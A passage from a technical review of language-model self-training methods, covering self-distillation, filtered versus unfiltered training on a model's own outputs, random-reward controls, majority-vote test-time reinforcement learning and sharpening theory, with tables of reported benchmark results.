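Training raised the score from 19.3% to 44.6% but added little new ability, since the untrained model scores 63.1% with thinking turned on. The trained students mostly learned to think when told not to. Their answers became about three to six times as long, and up to 70% of them contained a stray marker that closes a thinking section.

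For smaller models, the extra text had some effect. When the labelling copy had thinking off and the test had it on, Qwen3-1.7B scored 40.3% with the right solution and 35.9% with none. But it scored 40.5% with another problem's solution, so the solution's content didn't explain the gain. Zhang, Chow and colleagues at the National University of Singapore (2026) likewise found, in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, that training without any reference produced much of this model's improvement. When the student wrote long thinking answers during training instead of short direct ones, training lowered its scores instead of raising them.

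*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* reports such losses in thinking models from several families. A plausible reason is that the labelling copy is given the solution, so it assigns a low probability to "wait" when the student writes it and starts to check its work. The student then learns to stop checking. Hübotter and colleagues saw the same change as a benefit. They compare a wrong GRPO answer that contains "Wait" 25 times in 5,549 tokens with a correct SDPO answer of 764 tokens. The shorter style did not hurt performance on their multiple-choice science questions, but on competition mathematics a model seems to benefit from being able to go back and correct itself.

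### Which way the gradients point

An ideal labelling copy would multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same factor and leave the relative odds of the wrong answers unchanged. Suppose a model gives a correct answer a probability of 0.2 and two wrong answers 0.5 and 0.3. If the ideal copy multiplies the first by 4 and rescales, the target is (0.5, 0.31, 0.19) and the average push is (+0.30, −0.19, −0.11). The policy gradient, which is the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, gives (+0.16, −0.10, −0.06). The two differ only in length, and Adhinarta and colleagues prove that this holds for any single prompt with a right-or-wrong reward.

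They then measured how close the real methods come to this ideal by taking the cosine similarity between each method's update and the GRPO gradient on problems outside the training set. Cosine similarity is 1 for two updates in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Method and model | GRPO on the training problems | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| OPSD, Qwen3-8B (six versions) | +0.118 | −0.172 to −0.157 |
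| SDPO, Qwen3-8B | +0.121 | −0.167 |
| SDPO, Qwen3-14B | +0.070 | +0.013 |
| SDPO, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +0.422 | +0.062 |

All 24 versions of OPSD on the four Qwen models had negative values. The self-distillation gradients were far less noisy than GRPO's, so more data would not change their direction. The signal is as steady and detailed as the method's inventors promised, but on these models it doesn't point towards higher reward on new problems.

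The comparison somewhat favours GRPO, because GRPO also supplies the reference, and it covers only the first small step from the original model. When the labelling copy has thinking on and isn't given a solution, OPSD has a similarity of −0.157, yet it more than doubled Qwen3-8B's score with thinking off. The sign of the similarity at the first step is therefore a poor predictor of a long run's result, especially when the gain comes from a change of style.

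### When extra information can still help

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of the method, concludes that extra information helps only if the student can work it out alone at test time. For instance, a student trained on a solution that opens with an unexplained substitution learns to make the substitution without knowing when it applies.

Correct solutions can also conflict. Suppose one uses recursion and another uses a loop, and the student has started writing the recursion. A labelling copy shown the recursive solution gives high probability to continuing the recursion, while a copy shown the loop may give more probability to switching. Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Own Solutions*, prove that the student's best fit is an average of the two copies' predictions, which may not match any working program. GRPO did worse with each of the five distillation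 losses they added than it did alone.

Their method lets the reward decide the direction of each update and uses the labelling copy only to decide its size. A token gets more weight the more the solution changes the copy's prediction of it. On five benchmarks, this beat plain GRPO by 8.1% on average. However, the coding part of that comparison uses the same LiveCodeBench problems for training and testing, with different unit tests, and the same overlap inflated SDPO's results.

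The evidence is more favourable for agents that work through many steps with tools. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of extra information on three benchmarks for such agents and found that the information's content, format and source all affected the gains. With the most effective kind, OPSD and GRPO together outperformed matched runs of GRPO alone.

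## How much does outside selection add over training on everything?

With an unselected run as the control, the total gain of a filtered method splits exactly into two parts:

filtered − original = (unselected − original) + (filtered − unselected).

The first part is the effect of training on the model's own outputs, the second is the effect of selection, and either can be negative.

Three experiments come close enough to this design to roughly separate the effect of selection from the effect of training on everything. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), GLM-4.6 trained on its own attempts at long software tasks. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-14B trained on small games it had written. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), BAGEL, a model that both reads and draws images, learned to draw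 the right number of objects. Scores are percentages, and effects are percentage points.

| Model and task | Original score | Effect of own outputs | Effect of selection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6, agent and coding benchmarks | 40.5 | −20.0 | +21.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, games that launch | 8.8 | −0.2 | +5.0 | +4.8 |
| BAGEL, arithmetic in pictures | 5.7 | +10 | +7 | +17 |

Selection accounts for more than 100% of the gain in the first two rows and about 40% in the third. The GLM-4.6 result is the most dramatic but the least reliable, because its two training runs differ in other ways besides the filter.

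### What the runs must have in common

A fair comparison uses the same prompts, decoding settings, number of examples and number of training steps in both runs. It also tests the original model at the decoding settings that suit it best. For example, Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on only its correct responses to counting problems with one whole number as the answer. When sampled at T = 1, the original model was right 42.5% of the time and the trained models 51% to 54%, depending on the prompts. With greedy decoding, the original model scored 67.3% and the trained models between 65.9% and 69.6%. Judged only by the sampled scores, filtering appears to add about ten points, but switching to greedy decoding gives the original model a larger gain without any training.

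Filtering also shrinks the dataset and shifts it towards easy prompts. In one of Chaudhry's training sets, 34 of the 100 prompts were hard for the model, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers that passed the filter. A model trained on filtered answers may therefore score differently because it was trained on less data or easier problems.

Suppose a model answers 100 easy prompts correctly 90% of the time and 100 hard ones 10% of the time, and writes ten answers to each. A filter that keeps only correct answers leaves about 900 answers to easy prompts and 100 to hard ones. Two random subsets of the same total size can serve as controls.

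| Training set | Answers | From hard prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Random, same size as the filtered set | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Random, same number per prompt as the filtered set | 1,000 | 10% | 82% |
| Correct answers only | 1,000 | 10% | 100% |

The size-matched subset differs from the full set of answers only in the amount of data. Also matching the prompts changes the mix of problems, and the last step removes the remaining wrong answers.

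Matching the prompts raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 82%, because most of the answers then come from prompts the model finds easy. The filter's results determined how many answers to draw from each prompt, so the matched subset already contains some outside information. A study with only a prompt-matched control will therefore underestimate the benefit of selection, while one with only a size-matched control can't separate the effect of correct answers from the effect of easier problems.

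*3DCodeFactory* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies trajectories, which are full records of an agent's actions and their results, from an agent building 3D scenes. It compares training on 5,045 filtered trajectories with training on an equal number of unfiltered ones, drawn at random for the same tasks. A DeepSeek model generated the trajectories and Qwen models were trained on them, so this is not self-training, but the same comparison would work for self-training. It measures the effect of choosing between attempts at a task, but not the effect of dropping tasks on which every attempt failed.

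### The collapse of GLM-4.6

The tasks in *daVinci-Agency* come from chains of up to five linked pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. GLM-4.6, a large open-weight model, worked through each chain and built on its own earlier code. GLM-4.6 also judged the results, but this is external selection because it could compare each result with the change the project's developers had made. A trajectory needed a score of at least 0.8 out of 1 to enter the filtered set.

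Both training runs started from the same 1,181 task descriptions.

| Benchmark | Original | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, real software issues | 60.8 | 9.0 | 61.8 |
| Toolathlon, tool use | 15.7 | 0.0 | 14.4 |
| DS-1000, data-science code | 52.2 | 32.2 | 54.4 |
| τ²-bench, retail customer service | 67.5 | 56.8 | 63.2 |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.9 |
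| Average | 40.5 | 20.5 | 42.1 |

Both runs trained the model on its own outputs, and the filter evidently made a great difference, mostly by preventing damage. The filtered model's improvement over the original comes from SciCode, where the scores are consistent with solving seven more problems on a 65-problem test. Its average across the other four benchmarks was 0.6 points lower than the original's.

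The filtered run had two advantages besides selection. When the judge rejected a result, it wrote comments, and the model could revise its work up to three times, so some of the kept trajectories had benefited from outside feedback. The filtered set was also smaller, because trajectories that still failed were discarded. With the published settings, training makes two passes through the data with 64 trajectories per update, so a smaller set means fewer updates.

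The amount of training may matter a lot. The same work fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on six other datasets, three of them written by GLM-4.6.

| Training data | Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6, linked pull requests | 239 | 63.2 |
| CC-Bench, other models | 260 | 61.8 |
| GLM-4.6, pull requests in date order | 600 | 61.6 |
| GLM-4.6, single pull requests | 2,786 | 16.6 |
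| CodeAgent, other models | 59,939 | 18.4 |
| SWE-Smith, another model | 66,000 | 40.4 |

The three small datasets left the score close to its original 60.8, and the three large ones lowered it sharply. With the published settings, training on 239 trajectories takes about 7 updates, and training on 2,786 takes about 87. If each of the 1,181 tasks produced one unfiltered trajectory, the unfiltered run took about 37 updates. The description of the single-pull-request data includes no change to the filter, so filtered trajectories may have lowered the score almost as much as unfiltered ones. A run on a small random subset of unfiltered trajectories would show how much of the 21.6-point difference comes from selection and how much from training with fewer updates.

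### Games and contest programs

Zhou and colleagues controlled the amount of data much more carefully. They asked Qwen3-14B to write complete games for Godot, a free game engine, from one-paragraph descriptions. After they fine-tuned the model on 111 reference games, 8.8% of its attempts at 25 new tasks launched without errors. The model then wrote eight games for each training description, 888 in all.

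The strict filter kept the 73 of 888 games that launched without errors. The lenient filter checked only that the engine opened the project and quit normally, and it accepted all but one. Zhou and colleagues added 67 games from one filter or the other to the reference games and retrained from the original Qwen3-14B. The strict set raised the launch rate to 13.6%, while the lenient set, in which 54 of the 67 games were broken, left it at 8.6%. Adding 67 duplicates of reference games lowered it to 5.6%, so extra volume alone didn't help. After three rounds with the strict filter, the rate was 42.2%.

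The strict filter checks almost exactly what the test measures. A separate judge, whose ratings played no part in training, counted the games that both launched and matched their description. These rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per hundred attempts over the three rounds. Launches rose faster, nearly fivefold, so the share of launched games that matched their description fell from about 57% to 34%.

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on its own solutions to introductory contest problems. They kept some reference solutions in the training data and compared three sets of the model's solutions, each with 1,300 answers.

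| Answers added | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 41.5% |
| Passed every test | 25.5% | 44.8% |
| Passed at least half the tests, but not all | 22.5% | 41.0% |
| Valid syntax, failed at least one test | 20.3% | 38.3% |

The run in the last row leaves out every correct answer, so it is not unselected. Training on 1,300 wrong programs had no measurable effect on pass@1 but lowered pass@8, probably by making the model's attempts more alike.

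Zhou and colleagues then kept the problems and the number of answers fixed and changed only the share of answers that were correct.

| Correct answers in the set | Gain in pass@1 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 points |
| 87.5% | 6.3 points |
| 75% | 5.4 points |
| 50% | 3.6 points |
| 25% | 1.9 points |

The gain is almost proportional to the share of correct answers, so we can estimate the result of the missing unselected run. The starting model solved about 20% of new problems per attempt. If its training answers were right equally often, a random set would gain about 1.5 points, and selection would account for the other four-fifths of the 7.4-point gain. This estimate extrapolates slightly below the range in the table, but the set with no correct answers fits the same line.

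In another test, removing a quarter of 944 correct answers, and with them a quarter of the training steps, lowered the score by about 0.9 points, which is only just within the noise. Replacing the removed answers with duplicates of the remaining ones didn't lower the score, while replacing them with wrong answers lowered it by 2.2 points. A comparison like this could therefore be off by about a point if the numbers of training steps differ.

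A filter can reject many good answers without harm if enough remain. When Zhou and colleagues hid three-quarters of the correct answers to each problem but kept the training set the same size, the score changed by only 0.03 points. A strict filter does require generating more answers to fill the set. Generating more answers also improved the score more when the filter was strict. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 added 1.6 points when only fully correct answers counted, and a statistically insignificant 0.3 when the filter accepted programs that passed half the tests.

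### Pictures chosen by the model itself

BAGEL was tested on 300 tasks such as drawing as many erasers as the result of 3 − 2. It succeeded on 5.7% when it drew straight away and 42% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Niu and colleagues had it reason and draw, deleted the reasoning, and trained it to produce the same pictures directly.

One experiment compared training BAGEL on 5,000 filtered pictures with training it on 5,000 random ones. After training on the hardest type of task, the model scored 23% with filtering and 16% without. The filter was BAGEL's own judgement of whether a picture matched its instruction, so none of the seven-point difference comes from outside selection. With 300 test tasks, the difference is about twice its standard error.

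The gain from the random pictures fits the earlier argument about changing the prompt, because the model generated them in a mode that gives better results. Most of the pictures were probably wrong, since BAGEL with reasoning solved only 23% of the hardest test tasks, but training on them still helped.

### Rewards drawn at random

Reinforcement learning has a similar control, in which a coin toss decides the reward for each answer. On average this acts like a constant reward, so any reliable gain must come from another part of the training.

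*Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. By the same subtraction as before, correctness contributed 7.7 points. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models.

Their explanation starts with a limit in GRPO, the training algorithm they used. GRPO can make several updates from one batch of answers, and it stops pushing a token once its probability has moved too far from its original value, for example by more than 20%. A token with a probability of 90% can't rise by 20%, because that would take it above 100%, so the limit never blocks an upward push on it but can block a downward one. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes would otherwise cancel, so tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely,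 which sharpens the model's distribution.

Sharpening helped Qwen2.5-Math because its answers were already more accurate when it reasoned by writing out Python code, which it couldn't run. The share of answers containing code grew from 65% to more than 90% during training with random rewards. Llama and OLMo had no comparable behavior to strengthen. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, the reliable gain from random rewards disappeared.

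Wu and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, also in 2025. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word more than half the time, so it had probably seen the test during its original training. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved performance. Both explanations can be true, since sharpening could also make memorised answers more likely.

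Chaudhry ran the coin-toss control on Qwen3-4B-Base with newly generated counting problems, and accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7%, while in the matching run with correct rewards it rose to 78.7%. This recipe makes only one update per batch, so GRPO's limit has almost no effect. The fall comes from a single run and may be random drift.

Chaudhry's other control rewarded any answer, right or wrong, that stated a final result within the length limit. It raised accuracy at temperature 1 from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than fine-tuning on correct answers did, but greedy accuracy fell slightly, to 63.7%. Part of the apparent benefit of a correctness filter may therefore come from teaching the model to finish its answers.

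### What an exact verifier adds

Even a verifier that never makes a mistake may only make a model more consistent at problems it could already solve. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested this with small programs that transform text such as names and dates. A version of Qwen3-4B wrote a program for each transformation from two examples. An interpreter ran each program on further examples, and only programs that got all of them right entered the training set. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at least once.

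| Model | Easier tasks, 8 attempts | Easier tasks, 64 attempts | Harder tasks, 8 attempts | Harder tasks, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| After two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

The trained model does better than the original with 8 attempts but worse with 64. Strozzi repeated the training four times, and the result at 64 attempts held every time on both sets of tasks.

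A crossover like this can happen when training makes some problems much easier and others slightly harder. Suppose the original model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 3%, and training changes these rates to 40% and 1%. With 8 attempts, the average chance of solving a problem rises from 39% to 53%. With 64 attempts, it falls from 93% to 74%. A filter encourages this pattern because more of the training data comes from problems that the model already solves often.

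Strozzi did not include an unselected run, so the narrowing may not come from the filter. In the contest-programming experiment, training on wrong answers alone lowered pass@8 by three points, while training on correct ones raised it by three. So, at least up to eight attempts, training on the model's own text narrowed the range of problems it could solve, but correct answers more than made up for this.

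The games experiment found no crossover up to 32 attempts, where filtered training raised the share of tasks solved from 84% to 100%. But when Zhou and colleagues gave the starting model 512 attempts at the four tasks it had never solved, it solved all four. The starting model needed 25 to 35 attempts to match one attempt by the trained model. That is a large practical improvement, even if the trained model can't do anything the starting model couldn't.

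An exact verifier can also help more when its verdicts guide every training step. With the same prompts and verifier, Chaudhry found that GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher than fine-tuning on correct answers. The fine-tuning used answers the original model had written in advance, while GRPO generated new answers at every step and also trained on the incorrect ones. On one set of prompts, running the fine-tuning for three rounds, with new answers each time, closed 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point lead. Most of GRPO's gain was on hard problems, but again it didn't raise the share of problems the model could solve in many attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved 98% of 100 test problems and the GRPO models about 96%, a difference within the noise.

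Selection can sometimes do more than this. Strozzi cites ProRL, a much longer reinforcement-learning run whose trained model reportedly solved problems that the original model had failed at every number of attempts tested. Checking such claims takes many attempts. In Strozzi's own experiment, some types of task appeared impossible for the model only because the test contained five or fewer tasks of each of those types.

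### When the verifier makes mistakes

*When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) describes an outside verifier that helped on one test and did harm on another. A Qwen model wrote four answers to each question about an image, and a Gemini model scored them without seeing the correct answer. Training then used direct preference optimisation to raise the probability of the highest-scored answer relative to the lowest-scored one.

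On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, accuracy on new questions rose from 65% to 73%. On MMMU, which covers university subjects, accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 points on the questions used for training but fell by an average of 1.4 on new ones, across six combinations of a Qwen model and a Gemini verifier.

The verifier's mistakes explain only part of the poor result. When Lin used the correct answers to decide which response to prefer, the score on new questions rose by just 0.8 points, compared with an average fall of 1.4 points with the verifier. The verifier's mistakes therefore lowered the score by about 2.2 points. The other problem was that little of what the model learned carried over to new questions. The test had only 200 questions, so the 1.4-point fall could be chance.

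Comparing the verifier's preferences with and without a confidence filter gives stronger evidence. Without the filter, the preferred answer was correct in only 52% of pairs in one combination. Keeping only pairs in which the verifier was very confident in the preferred answer can raise this to 87%. Training on the filtered pairs did better on new questions than training on all pairs in all six combinations, and turned the average loss into a gain of about one point.

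Wrong preferences do more damage than missing ones. If the verifier ranks a wrong answer above a right one, the first update is exactly the reverse of the correct one. In a simple model where all pairs have equal weight, reversing a quarter of them cancels half the signal, and reversing half cancels all of it.

The training method also determines which verifier mistakes do more harm. In filtered fine-tuning, a correct answer that the verifier rejects is left out of the training data, which is why hiding three-quarters of the correct answers did no harm. GRPO treats the rejected answer as a failure and trains the model away from it. Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO with a verifier that either rejected a quarter of the correct answers or accepted a quarter of the wrong ones. During training, the model's answers were right 69.6% of the time with a perfect verifier, 62.9% when the verifier accepted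 some wrong answers, and 60.8% when it rejected some correct ones. On new problems, the results were too noisy to tell which kind of mistake did more harm.

### Why short programs and long agent tasks gave different results

Unselected training improved all six models in Apple's single-turn coding experiments, but it halved GLM-4.6's average benchmark score. No published experiment has tried both kinds of training on one model with the same recipe, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. Unselected training can also make a model worse at single-turn coding, as Lee and Liang's unfiltered run did with Qwen3-4B.

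The experiments rule out the simplest explanation, that wrong answers always harm training. Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved after training on text that was mostly gibberish. In the contest-programming experiment, training on wrong programs did not change pass@1. The game experiment involved long outputs, since a complete game has several files and can run to nearly 20,000 tokens. Adding mostly broken games did no measurable harm, although the reference games that stayed in the training set may have protected the model.

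Mistakes can affect more later steps in long tasks. The trajectories in the final 239-example dataset for GLM-4.6 average 116 tool calls. If each call had a 1% chance of a serious error, only 31% of trajectories that long would be free of serious errors. After an error, every later action responds to a broken project, and training on the whole record teaches the model to carry on from there. This is a plausible explanation for the damage, but no experiment has tested it. It is also incomplete, because the average update at T = 1 is zero even when some samples are bad. A nonzero average would require something else, such as lower-temperature sampling, repeated passes over the data or a change in the prompt.

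The prompt did change between training and testing. GLM-4.6 generated its trajectories in two agent programs, and the SWE-bench test used a third, with its own commands and formats. A model that had learned the training formats too thoroughly might fail in the new program even if it could still code. That could explain the near-total failure on SWE-bench, but not the 20-point loss on DS-1000, which asks for ordinary code. Since the filtered trajectories came from the same two programs, this explanation also requires the unfiltered run to have learned their formats more strongly than the filtered run did, perhaps because it trained for longer.

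The amount of training can't fully explain the collapse, because Apple's instruct models improved over 2,500 steps. Their labels were generated with settings chosen to reshape the output distribution helpfully, and nobody has looked for equivalent settings for long agent tasks. The most informative next experiment would train GLM-4.6 on a few hundred unfiltered trajectories, matched to the filtered ones by task and number, with no revisions in either set. If the scores still collapsed, bad trajectories would be the likely cause. If the scores held steady, the original collapse would have more to do with how much the model trained.

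## Can the model's own votes or confidence replace outside selection?

Internal selection can raise accuracy without outside facts, because a model's most common answer is often more accurate than a single sample. Suppose a model answers a question with A, B or C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Drawing many samples shows which answer is most probable, and a vote makes that answer the label. With three votes and ties broken at random, the label is A 56% of the time. With 64 votes, it is A about 97% of the time.

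The table compares training on every answer with two methods that use internal signals, one that rewards the majority answer and one that lowers the entropy of the answers. We assume there are enough votes for A to win.

| Training | First average push on the scores of A, B and C | End point | Accuracy if A is right | Accuracy if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer, T = 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 50% | 30% |
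| Reward the majority answer | (+0.25, −0.15, −0.10) | (1, 0, 0) | 100% | 0% |
| Lower the entropy | (+0.17, −0.05, −0.12) | (1, 0, 0) | 100% | 0% |

The samples look the same whether A or B is right, so the vote picks A either way. Voting still helps if A is right often enough. If A is right on two-thirds of such questions and B on the rest, a single sample is right 43% of the time and the vote is right 67% of the time.

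### Rewarding the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on the test questions themselves, without the answers, a method it calls test-time reinforcement learning. At each step, the model writes 64 responses to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. A response gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the responses to raise the average reward. The model votes again at every step, so the labels can change as it learns.

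The table shows single-attempt accuracy before and after training. AMC is a school mathematics competition, like AIME but easier, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
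| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model finished more than 20 points above its original 16-sample vote on AMC, whereas a model trained on one fixed set of majority labels would be expected to end up no better than the original vote. The improvement is possible because all questions share the same weights. Training on one question can change the model's most common answer to a different question, and the next vote on that question can then produce a better label.

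The main comparison is with the untrained model, so it doesn't separate the effect of voting from the training's other effects. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also the model whose MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points with random rewards. Some of the gain may come from learning to finish within the 3,072-token limit. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, the smaller model's average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624 while its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, so the untrained model probably ran out of space on many easy questions. On the hardest level, accuracy rose by only 16.8 points.

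Zuo and colleagues also try to explain why training works on AIME. The first votes produced the right label for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. If the answers are widely scattered, most wrong answers don't match the wrong label, so they correctly get a reward of 0.

But mostly correct rewards don't guarantee a helpful update. Suppose a wrong answer wins the vote with 17% of the responses, 5% are right, and the remaining 78% are scattered among other wrong answers. Then 78% of the rewards are correct, but the average push raises the winning wrong answer's score by 0.14 and lowers the right answer's by about 0.01. Useful learning must therefore come from questions where the vote is right, or from changes that help on all questions, such as finishing in time.

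### Lowering entropy

Entropy minimisation needs no label. It trains the model to make its own output distribution less spread out, so the quantity it minimises is

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y).

The direction that lowers the entropy H fastest is the average of log p(y) ∇log p(y) over the model's own samples. This is the policy gradient with log p(y) as the reward, so more likely outputs get a higher reward. In the example, only A has an above-average log-probability, so only A's score rises at first.

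This reward also favours particular wordings when it is applied to complete responses. EMPO (Qingyang Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups responses with equivalent answers and lowers the entropy over the groups. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) ran EMPO on 83 AMC problems with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 69.6%, compared with 70.3% for test-time reinforcement learning. The similar results make sense, since both methods favour the answer that is already most common.

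### Having the model check its own answers

A model can also judge an answer by reading it, which may reveal mistakes that many samples share. Lee and Liang do this with their three-stage check, then use ordinary SFT on the accepted solutions. They also run SFT without the filter as a control, which many studies of internal selection lack. The table shows Qwen3-4B's scores on two mathematics competitions, AIME 2026 and the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

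| Training data | AIME 2026 | HMMT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 39.3 |
| Own solutions, unfiltered | 62.3 | 41.0 |
| Filtered by one question about correctness, asked five times | 64.7 | 43.7 |
| Filtered by the three-stage check, each stage repeated three times | 61.0 | 45.7 |
| Filtered by the three-stage check, each stage repeated five times | 69.3 | 46.0 |

Training with the strictest filter raised the average by 8.4 points. Training on everything raised it by 2.4, so selection added the other 6.0. (The abstract's figure of 16.7 points is the sum of the gains on the two tests.) In coding, unfiltered training lowered scores, but selection raised them above where they started.

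The estimate of 6.0 points may be too high for mathematics. Lee and Liang tried nine combinations of the number of candidates and the number of repeated checks. On AIME 2026, only the strictest combination, with eight candidates per question, scored clearly above the unfiltered run. The other eight scored close to it, between 60.3% and 64.0%. On four validation tests, the unfiltered run gained an average of 3.8 points and the strictest filter gained 5.0, so selection added only 1.2 points there.

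There is better evidence that the checks contain useful information. When the untrained model wrote eight solutions to each test question and used the same checks to choose one, it scored 68.0% on AIME 2026 and 45.3% on HMMT. This takes up to 168 model calls per question, while the trained model scores slightly higher with one.

### What sharpening can achieve, and what it needs

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* how a model can improve without new information. Finding the most probable complete response can be extremely hard, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. But the model can easily calculate the probability of a response that has already been written, so it can use that probability to judge its own samples. Training can then make the best ones easier to produce.

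A "self-reward" is any score the model computes for its own responses. Most of the theory uses log p(y | x), the log-probability of the complete response y to the prompt x. A trained model is called sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives the original model's most likely response a probability of at least 1 − δ. If that probability exceeds one half, greedy decoding always produces the response, because each of its tokens must have a probability above one half given the tokens before it.

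Huang and colleagues study two ways to shift a model's probability toward its likeliest responses. The first samples N responses to each prompt and uses SFT to train the model on the likeliest one. The second uses reinforcement learning with the self-reward and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. Ideally, this makes each response's new probability proportional to p^(1 + 1/β), where p is its original probability. If A, B and C in the example are complete responses and β is 1, the probabilities are squared and rescaled, and A's rises from 0.50 to 0.66.

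Sampling can only find the likeliest response if the model sometimes writes it. The coverage coefficient measures how difficult this is:

C = the average over prompts of 1 / p(likeliest response).

If that response has a probability of 0.1 on half of the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, C is (10 + 1,000)/2 = 505. Fifty samples include it 99.5% of the time on the first kind of prompt, but only 5% of the time on the second. The total number of samples the SFT method needs is proportional to C/ε². Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that draws a fixed number of samples per prompt and scores them can do much better. Drawing more samples only where they are needed reduces this to about C/ε. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes avoid the dependence on coverage, if the set of possible models has enough structure.

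The theory guarantees that training finds likely responses, but not that those responses are correct. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks and found that choosing the most likely of 50 samples often gave better accuracy than greedy decoding.

The most likely response can also give a different answer from the majority vote. Suppose one solution with a probability of 0.2 ends in 42, while ten different solutions with a probability of 0.05 each end in 36. The solution ending in 42 gets the highest log-probability reward, but 36 wins the vote by 50% to 20%. Voting can therefore use agreement between different lines of reasoning, which the probability of a single response doesn't measure.

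### When agreement rewards mistakes

If the most common answer is wrong, rewarding it makes it more common and more likely to win the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop, a form of confirmation bias. In the extreme case, a model could answer "0" to every question. Every vote would be unanimous, every response would get a reward of 1, and the entropy of the answers would be zero. GRPO could not undo this, because it gets no training signal from a group of responses with equal rewards.

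Longer training doesn't always go that far. Gkountouras and colleagues used test-time reinforcement learning on 339 mathematics problems, none of them from AIME 2024. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 32.5% to 41.4% by step 220, then slipped to 39.4%. The drop is small for a test of 30 problems, but a developer without correct answers couldn't know when to stop training.

The paper's own method normally trains the model to match a frozen copy of itself that is given extra text. When the copy instead shared the model's changing weights, the training loss reached zero within five steps, and every response then ran to the length limit without giving an answer. This collapse did not show up in the loss because the two copies agreed perfectly.

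*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of wrong labels. The first is sampling error, which more votes reduce. If A is right in the opening example, 64 votes still produce a different winner about 3% of the time. The second is bias, where the answer that would win with unlimited votes is wrong. In that case, more votes only make the wrong label more consistent, and Wang and colleagues note that bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

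Several remedies deal with unreliable votes:

- Wang and colleagues make smaller updates on questions where the vote could easily have gone another way. Their method matched or beat the strongest earlier version of test-time reinforcement learning in 24 of 30 comparisons.
- Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, reward an answer only if it meets strict standards of agreement, and also train the model away from answers that are probably wrong.
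- *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the whole distribution of answers, because a plain vote gives the same label whether A wins by 50% to 30% or by 90% to 5%.

Using the model's own votes or confidence can't correct a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. The *Tool Verification* method can sometimes correct one because it checks answers with an external tool, which makes it a form of external selection.

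In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) instead drop any problem that the model being trained already answers the same way in every sample. The model writes the problems itself from topic names such as "Abstract Algebra", and must first reproduce its answer in a fresh context and again after rewording the question. The answer is used only as extra input for the labelling copy of the model, whose weights are a slow-moving average of those of the model being trained. Accuracy on MMLU rose by 10.2 points for Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model. The checks should catch unclear questions and unstable answers, but a consistently wrong answer could pass them.

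### Does consensus training do more than sharpen?

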